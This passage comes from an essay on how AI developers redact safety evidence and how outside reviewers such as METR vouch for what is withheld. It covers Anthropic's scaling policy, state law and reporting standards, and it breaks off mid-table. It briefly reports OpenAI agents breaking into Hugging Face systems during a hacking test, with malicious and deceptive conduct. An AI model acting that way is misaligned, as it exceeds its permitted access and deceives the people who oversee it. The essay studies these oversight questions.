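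That was less certain under a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in autumn 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes the draft as a variation on one of the three, the FRONTIER Act, and doubts that it was clearly better than no law at all, given how much state law it would have displaced. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law could therefore give officials more evidence while leaving the public with fewer explanations of what is missing.

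### When Anthropic considers a report "significantly redacted"

Developers wrote safety policies before legislators passed laws on safety, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes those policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Unlike those laws, Anthropic's policy defines when a public report gives readers too little information.

Anthropic reached this position gradually. In October 2024 it promised only to release key information about its tests, without sensitive details. Earlier versions of its policy also committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a policy that relies more on public risk reports, so the quality of those reports now matters more. It argued that if one company paused, less careful companies might determine how fast the field moves.

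Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations (including contracts with other organisations), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic says its reasons are not limited to these, whereas California's list is closed. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. The policy is stricter than California's law because it has no exception for gaps too sensitive to mention, but looser because it makes the explanation a goal rather than a duty. In August readers could find out that an incident was missing, and the policy guaranteed them only that.

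A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that someone reading only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". Like Lord Phillips's test of effective instructions, this standard depends on what readers can do with what they have learned. It is also rightly based on a specialist reader rather than an ordinary member of the public.

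The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The first two have already approved the report and are unlikely to conclude that it hides too much, but the policy appears to let any one of the four decide, so the trust could act alone. Anthropic also relies on its employees to object. Until July it had to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to show it to only 200 people, because some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely. The rest of those staff see a version with minimal redactions. Having 200 people who can object is still a real check, but the information now hidden from the others is the kind most likely to matter.

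If a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer read the private version and comment publicly, including on the redactions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help people make biological weapons does not count unless it has also crossed that threshold. Anthropic does not have to publish more or stop relying on the evidence it withheld, whereas a British minister must do one or the other when a suspect has learned too little.

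In August Anthropic did not believe it had crossed the threshold, so the rule did not require an outside review, even if the missing incident left readers unable to judge the "low" rating. The trust can request a review at any time, but the results may stay private. Anthropic has also arranged reviews voluntarily, on its own terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review, a power it would not have over a review under the policy.

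Reviews are needed because readers cannot check the conclusion themselves, and that problem can arise with any dangerous model. For now, though, it makes sense to concentrate reviewers on the models that could change the pace of research, because no established organisations do this work and Anthropic calls it an experiment. The trust's power to request a review partly fills the gap this leaves, provided that the trust insists on publication.

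### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the normal rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase (3 × 3). At twice that pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

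The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, but a reader of the public report could as easily have assumed 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review but left in the figure of 1.97, so it could probably have published a more precise number in August without revealing much.

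On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. Yet the safety document for its newest model, dated 9 November, said that model had probably not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

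It is unclear whether Anthropic's rule on outside review now applies. The rule refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, and a company that meets the threshold only because it expects a model to cross it may not have one yet. However, Anthropic says elsewhere in the policy that the threshold is meant to define "highly capable" models. It also plans outside review of its risk reports once it reaches the threshold, and does not make this depend on redactions. The better reading is that the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, needs a review. Outsiders cannot check the November decision because, according to METR, Anthropic's redactions withheld forecasts about future models from the public.

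If Anthropic broke its own redaction rules, the consequences would mostly be internal. Employees can complain anonymously, and the company promises to investigate. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The company has sometimes admitted mistakes voluntarily. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.

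California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but Anthropic says it addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from the policy. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi lists, calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. The separation also affects what a developer must disclose about redactions. SB 53 requires it to describe them in documents it publishes to comply with the Act, so the duty may not cover a voluntary risk report, even when that report contains the more important evidence.

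### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about major releases, including the scope of the tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks, its reasons for releasing the model and any other context that was decisive. Taken literally, the last item means that OpenAI could not base a release on a piece of evidence without mentioning it. But the framework allows the company to redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI alone decides what is necessary, and it does not promise to indicate each omission.

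The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses mainly on disclosure to governments. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses a serious risk that Google has not addressed, the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities. The framework has no rule on redactions in public reports and no test of whether a report gives readers enough information.

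Neither company's framework penalises the company for publishing too little. Readers of their reports therefore depend mainly on California's law. If a company removes a test result from a summary the law requires, it must normally say what kind of information is missing and why, but it need not say whether the model passed.

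## Outside reviewers who see the unredacted safety evidence

A reviewer who has read a removed test result can tell the public whether it mattered without revealing it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done this for several AI developers, and its reviews are the most detailed evidence so far on whether a reviewer can stand in for readers who see only the public version. According to KSL, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to bill for AI use. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even with this funding, it needs the developers' permission to see their evidence.

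### Small redactions in two early reviews

METR began with a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy. It gave METR the report with and without the redactions and asked for public comment on them. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers judged the redactions on four criteria:

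1. Scope: how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of material it was.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
3. Balance: whether Anthropic had weighed its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether the removed material bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered its training data, how it trained its models and how one model differed from the next. METR found these redactions reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact.

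METR did recommend that Anthropic summarise one set of removed passages, because METR had relied on them. They explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability from an earlier model to Opus 4, and from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Anthropic responded by adding that it had given METR some details about Opus 4.1 and an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. It did not publish the estimate. A court would probably consider this a thin gist, because readers learn what kind of evidence exists but not what it showed.

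METR achieved more with its questions than with its comments on the redactions. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Special advocates hope to find such mistakes in cross-examination. METR also wanted to check the other replies by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview before it published. It could not publish the replies.

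In March 2026 METR applied the same criteria to a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR would also have added "operational security" to the label on the public safety redaction. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to readers' understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The removed material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

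The wrong label did no harm in this case, but only someone who had read the passage could have noticed it. Under California's law, such a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

METR also compared Anthropic's claims with their sources. Anthropic had written that none of 16 surveyed staff thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were in another public document, so a patient outsider could have found them too, but Anthropic was more likely to act on objections from a reviewer it had invited. It revised the report after METR's first draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

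Anthropic kept considerable control over both reviews. It read the 2025 review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. In March it could veto the whole review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers redact its reviews but not veto them.

### Evidence that never reached the report

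These reviews dealt with passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. If a developer never puts evidence in its report, there is no redaction to judge. In March METR asked more than two dozen questions and privately learned of several such omissions, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included the information. For example, Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments used a flawed method and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than the published results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the ability those experiments tested and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in other experiments. METR could mention this in its own review, but someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known about it.

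The problem was larger in METR's next review, published in May 2026, which covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests. Readers could not have learned that this evidence was missing by counting redactions.

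METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented, but newer evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. A reader who learned only that an outside reviewer agreed with the rating would miss all of this, so reviewers need to be able to publish their reasons as well as their conclusions.

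### What a redaction statement adds

In May 2026 METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it used them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

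METR opened its review with a redaction statement, in which a reviewer says publicly whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

Suppose a developer has removed an account of one incident and, as California's law requires, says so and gives a reason. Readers still cannot tell whether the incident should change their view of the risk. If a reviewer who has read the account says that it was not important to the reviewer's conclusions, readers who trust the reviewer have an answer. The developer also gives up almost no secrecy, since the statement reveals none of the account's contents.

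METR was unusually frank about how much its statement could leave out. It flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mention these individually. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to the assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, but stood by its conclusions.

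The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. If a fifth company had taken part and left when METR found something alarming, the public report could have looked the same. The four that stayed may therefore be more careful than the rest of the industry, or more willing to be seen taking part, and readers cannot find out. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, who chairs the Afghanistan inquiry, required evidence of a compelling public interest before he would conceal that a hearing had taken place. METR offered companies similar secrecy in advance because it thought this would help it work with them.

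### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

A redaction statement does not help if the reviewer was never allowed to look for the answer. This became the main complaint about an investigation in August 2026. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skills that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and METR called the result a "brief independent investigation".

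OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigators, who could examine only what happened between 7 and 13 July, although the activity had started earlier and continued later. The seven questions they had to answer did not include how and why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a broader pattern. They could not query the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, and OpenAI could redact their report.

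The original plan allowed only two days on OpenAI's premises, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the records, using tokens that would have cost about $400,000 at list prices. They mostly used a model that had played a minor part in the incident. They found that one AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive, although they had no specific evidence that the omission was deliberate.

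Critics argued against calling such an investigation independent. If OpenAI disliked the findings, it could redact them, refuse access next time or stop supplying free tokens, while taking credit for its openness. Some wanted a law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents and giving those investigators powers like those of the American agency that investigates air crashes.

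Others thought partial access was far better than none. OpenAI let the investigators return twice when the data they first received proved inadequate, and outsiders learned much more than they had from the company's own account. OpenAI also said that its own researchers could not access the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The defenders are right that the investigation was worth doing, but their argument does not answer the complaint about scope. Readers of a safety report most need to know whether an incident was isolated or one of many. OpenAI's terms did not let the investigators address that question, and even complete freedom to publish would not have solved this problem.

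### Six reviewers inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits.

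Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings under these terms. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may be as valuable as the computer access, because a reviewer can ask for a document only if somebody has mentioned it.

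CNA describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. Reviewers in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those at the bottom carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Much of the evidence about biological weapons is too dangerous to publish, so this is where readers most need a reviewer, but for now that reviewer has the least access and freedom.

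Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, thought this comparison counted against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. A more basic weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms with it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

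Developers have some reason to worry about leaks, because anyone who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

In its March review, METR could tell readers that the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions. It could not say this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. That report is therefore the hardest test so far of whether a reviewer can stand in for the public. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive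 with little warning.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked between 12 August and 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them scores for models it had not released.

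METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

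At the top of the report, METR stated that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Its agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose this. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

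Outsiders can still check part of the argument. METR published the growth in the test scores, with its margin of error, and explained how other methods changed the result. It also published some of the staff's impressions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, but METR relied on much more than this.

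METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress from accelerating further. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A sceptic can therefore dispute METR's estimate of how much research has already sped up, but has to take its view of what comes next largely on trust.

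METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. In a passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR accepted that the public could not weigh this evidence for itself and would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such important questions.

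Ambiguous evidence is much harder to delegate to a reviewer than a clear fact. If a removed passage gives the date of a test, any honest reviewer can confirm that it changes nothing. But suppose the passage contains a chart showing that Anthropic's training methods began to improve faster in June. METR might attribute the change to AI. A researcher at another company might recognise that Anthropic had just adopted two ideas from papers published that spring. METR cannot show that researcher the chart, so nobody offers the other explanation. The man under a control order could not offer his alibi for much the same reason, although an alibi is a fact rather than an interpretation.

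Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably did not go to Anthropic looking for this result, which is somewhat reassuring. But if what the team saw inside the company changed its mind, sceptics outside are missing evidence that might change theirs.

### How the public report understated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published its review of the section on research in Anthropic's August risk report, having read both the private and public versions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but according to KSL it judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

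In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added in private that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

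The public statement was not false. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also warned readers it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. But a factor of two was part of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and the public version did not tell readers that the company, which thought it was below that threshold, also considered it plausible that it was not.

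METR noticed this because it could compare the two versions. A duty to describe redactions might not have revealed it, since a developer can describe every gap accurately and still summarise its own uncertainty badly. This is the clearest case of an outside reviewer correcting a public account of withheld safety evidence, and it is a strong argument for having such reviewers.

But the correction was limited, because Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR published it almost twelve weeks after the risk report, which itself described the position in mid-July. Readers relied on the weaker account until then, which was a long time in a field moving about twice as fast as before.

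METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision about the redactions but was still considering the arguments on both sides.

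The reason is serious, because if there is no obvious obstacle to faster progress, an account of what is driving it could be very useful to a less careful company. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helps approve its risk reports. No one outside the company decided whether the danger of helping competitors outweighed the public's need for the evidence.

For the November report, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Under the terms it announced in October, it might have had to publish more. McCandlish explained that work on the report had begun well before the arrangement for reviewers inside the company and was separate from it. The new categories for redaction are supposed to be narrow. If they do not cover training methods in general, the six METR employees may be able to publish evidence that their colleagues could not. Their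 first major disagreement with Anthropic should show how narrow the categories are.

### Reviewers and special advocates compared

Like a special advocate, METR sees secret evidence on behalf of people who cannot. The table compares the position of a British special advocate with METR's position at Anthropic under the October terms.

| | Special advocate | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The government appoints the advocate, but the excluded person almost always chooses who it will be. | Anthropic chooses the reviewer. |
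| Duty | To act in the excluded person's interests | To assess the risk and inform the public |
| Access | The closed material in the case, and anything more the court orders | Most internal systems, as far as Anthropic agrees |
| Publication | Needs permission to communicate about the case after seeing the secret evidence | Can publish findings without approval, apart from limited redactions |
| Dispute over secrecy | A judge decides. | METR can object in public, but Anthropic decides. |

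Experts quoted by CNA worried about reviewers' independence because the public has no say in who reviews the evidence on its behalf. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report, but Thezvi noted when the report came out, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had not done so. Letting the trust or a regulator choose the reviewer would remove a source of pressure, although few organisations can yet review this evidence.

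METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly, telling readers in May that its evidence was inadequate and in November that the public report had understated the acceleration. But in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk it was reviewing was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, which is when a developer would have most reason to limit access or delay publication.

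METR's duty is also harder than an advocate's in one respect, because METR must both look for flaws in the developer's case and decide how serious they are, after talking mainly to the developer's own staff. An advocate argues one side and leaves the decision to a judge, who hears the government argue the other. Lord Justice Sedley's warning about how convincing a case seems when only one side has spoken applies to reviewers too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them by codename, so other METR staff cannot always help.

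Outside review is also harder because AI safety lacks settled standards. A special advocate and a judge both know what counts as reasonable suspicion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. She thinks the field cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on judgements whose basis nobody else can see. If she is right, researchers need published evidence to work out which figures matter, even if a reviewer can check a company's figures in private.

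METR now has better access than most advocates. It can question the people who ran the tests and look for documents that nobody thought to give it, whereas an advocate mostly works from files the government has selected. But either could easily lose that access. Officials removed Rachel Toney's files from her safe while she was representing Abu Faraj al-Libi, and the METR team works on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices.

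METR also loses less than an advocate does by being unable to discuss the secrets with the people it serves. An advocate may need an alibi that only the client can supply, but few members of the public know anything about a model that METR doesn't. When METR noticed that an open summary gave a misleading impression of the closed evidence, it could say so publicly, and did, whereas an advocate would have needed permission to tell the excluded person.

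The advocate could, however, go to a judge, who could make the government choose between improving the summary and giving up the evidence. When METR found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, it had nobody to ask for a better version. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's report may have influenced the announcement, but McCandlish had already promised a statement about this. Anthropic did not have to restore any redacted passages, and it could have kept its models in use whatever METR had found.

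## What a sufficient summary of a secret safety test would contain

Even if METR could demand a better summary from a developer, it would still need a definition of one. Courts and trade officials have definitions, and most depend on what readers can do with the information, such as supply an alibi. Before borrowing these definitions for AI, we should ask what readers of a safety report could supply.

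### What outside experts can do with a summary

Experts can sometimes show that a test result does not mean what it seemed to mean. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its older model o1, which could suggest that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had also disclosed that the model only had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44 per cent on that version and o1 scored 35 per cent, so the first version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models.

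Reed and colleagues also looked at Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests, which Google had compared only with those of its own earlier models. When they added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison was rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The legal reasoning therefore applies in part to safety tests. Few members of the public could have made either point, but specialists could, and they needed only a few facts about the method. An alibi usually has to come from the suspect, whereas many people can criticise a test, including a reviewer with private access, so publication is somewhat less essential than disclosure to a suspect.

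Two other differences favour more disclosure. A developer usually earns money if its model passes, so it has a stronger interest in the result than most ministers have in a control order. The developer also uses secret evidence to justify exposing other people to a risk, whereas a minister uses it to restrict someone who may be dangerous. A strict rule is therefore easier to defend for developers, because ignoring their secret evidence usually leads to a delayed or more restricted release, while ignoring a minister's may let a dangerous person go free. The delay or restriction is still a real loss, especially if the model would have been useful.

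### What each view would require before a release

Supporters of a fixed minimum would let a developer rely on a secret test only if the developer published enough about it for a specialist to make a specific criticism. A developer that could not safely publish that much would have to justify releasing the model without relying on the test. It could assume that the model has the dangerous ability and show that the safeguards are strong enough anyway.

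Under a sliding scale, a developer might publish less about a minor update that an outside reviewer had examined. It would have to publish much more about a model whose weights anyone can download, because it could not take the model back after release.

People who think an independent judge is enough would not insist on a public summary, but they would require the judge to read all the evidence and have the power to stop the model's release. Developers don't need approval from METR or the EU AI Office to release a model, so current practice in Europe and the United States fails to meet even the standard that allows the most secrecy.

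The strictest view needs an adjustment because a developer could use it as an excuse to ignore its own secret evidence of danger. A sensible version would stop the developer from using unpublished tests to justify release, but still require it to act on any that weigh against release.

### Standards for reporting tests

The most detailed proposal for what to publish is STREAM, a standard for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under its 28 criteria, a developer reports how many questions the test had, who wrote and checked the answers, which version of the model was tested and whether the safeguards were on. The developer also reports how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability,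 how uncertain the score is and how well human experts did. It must state which scores would show that the dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues expected developers to object that some of this information is hazardous to publish. They would let a developer black out parts of a sample question if readers could still see how hard it was. In their invented sample, the model is asked for a way to modify a pathogen, and the names of the pathogen and the trait involved are blacked out. Readers still learn that the model had to write a detailed laboratory protocol and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test. If a developer cannot publish a detail, it can share that detail with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish the body's statement about it. A statement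 about a particular detail is more informative than a general assurance that no redaction mattered.

STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a badly designed test. The criteria are meant to let outsiders notice the bad design.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on STREAM, measured how far developers already met it in their spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the figures for the test that each developer reported most fully.

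| Developer and model | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They contained no sample questions, no full account of how the testers had brought out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making them. Readers could not tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan.

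The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores do not show that they ignored it. But the researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and other companies published less. The researchers also gave credit for a withheld detail if a third party had vouched for it, so a need for secrecy cannot fully explain the low scores. Later reports may well be better, since Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving.

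In September 2026 more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. They want evaluators inside AI companies to be free to publish their findings and evidence. A company could ask only for temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit is a good idea because a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. The permitted reasons are broader than they look, since Anthropic could probably have used them to justify many of the redactions in METR's November report.

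The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently left or hope to join. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. This matters for summaries because readers have to trust whoever vouches for the missing details.

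California may eventually set stricter rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September that create a registry of evaluators and standards for their employers. He also asked experts to advise whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. One proposal for such audits has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. If a summary included the level, readers would know how thorough the audit was.

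### Twelve tasks out of forty

In this invented example, a developer has 40 secret tasks that test whether a model can plan dangerous biological experiments. The developer considers a model dangerous if it solves at least 16 of them (40 per cent). Its new model solves 12 (30 per cent), and the developer announces that the model scored below the danger threshold.

The announcement is true, but 40 tasks are only a small sample of those the developer might have set. With other tasks of the same kind, the model might have done better or worse. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson formula:

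(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.30), n is the number of tasks (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.318 ± 0.137, so the interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent. The model's true success rate could therefore be above the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would solve 12 or fewer of the 40 tasks about one time in eight.

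If the model had solved 30 of 100 tasks, its score would also have been 30 per cent, but the interval would have ended just below 40. Readers therefore need to know roughly how many tasks there were. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a score of 83 out of 100 gives an interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so a second model that scores 87 may not be better.

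The developer could publish its result at three levels of detail:

| Level | Published summary | What a specialist could do |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model scored below our danger threshold on a secret biology test. | Believe it or doubt it. |
| Result | The model solved between 28 and 33 per cent of the tasks. There were between 35 and 45 tasks, and the threshold was 40 per cent. | Calculate that the true rate could be above the threshold, and ask for a larger test. |
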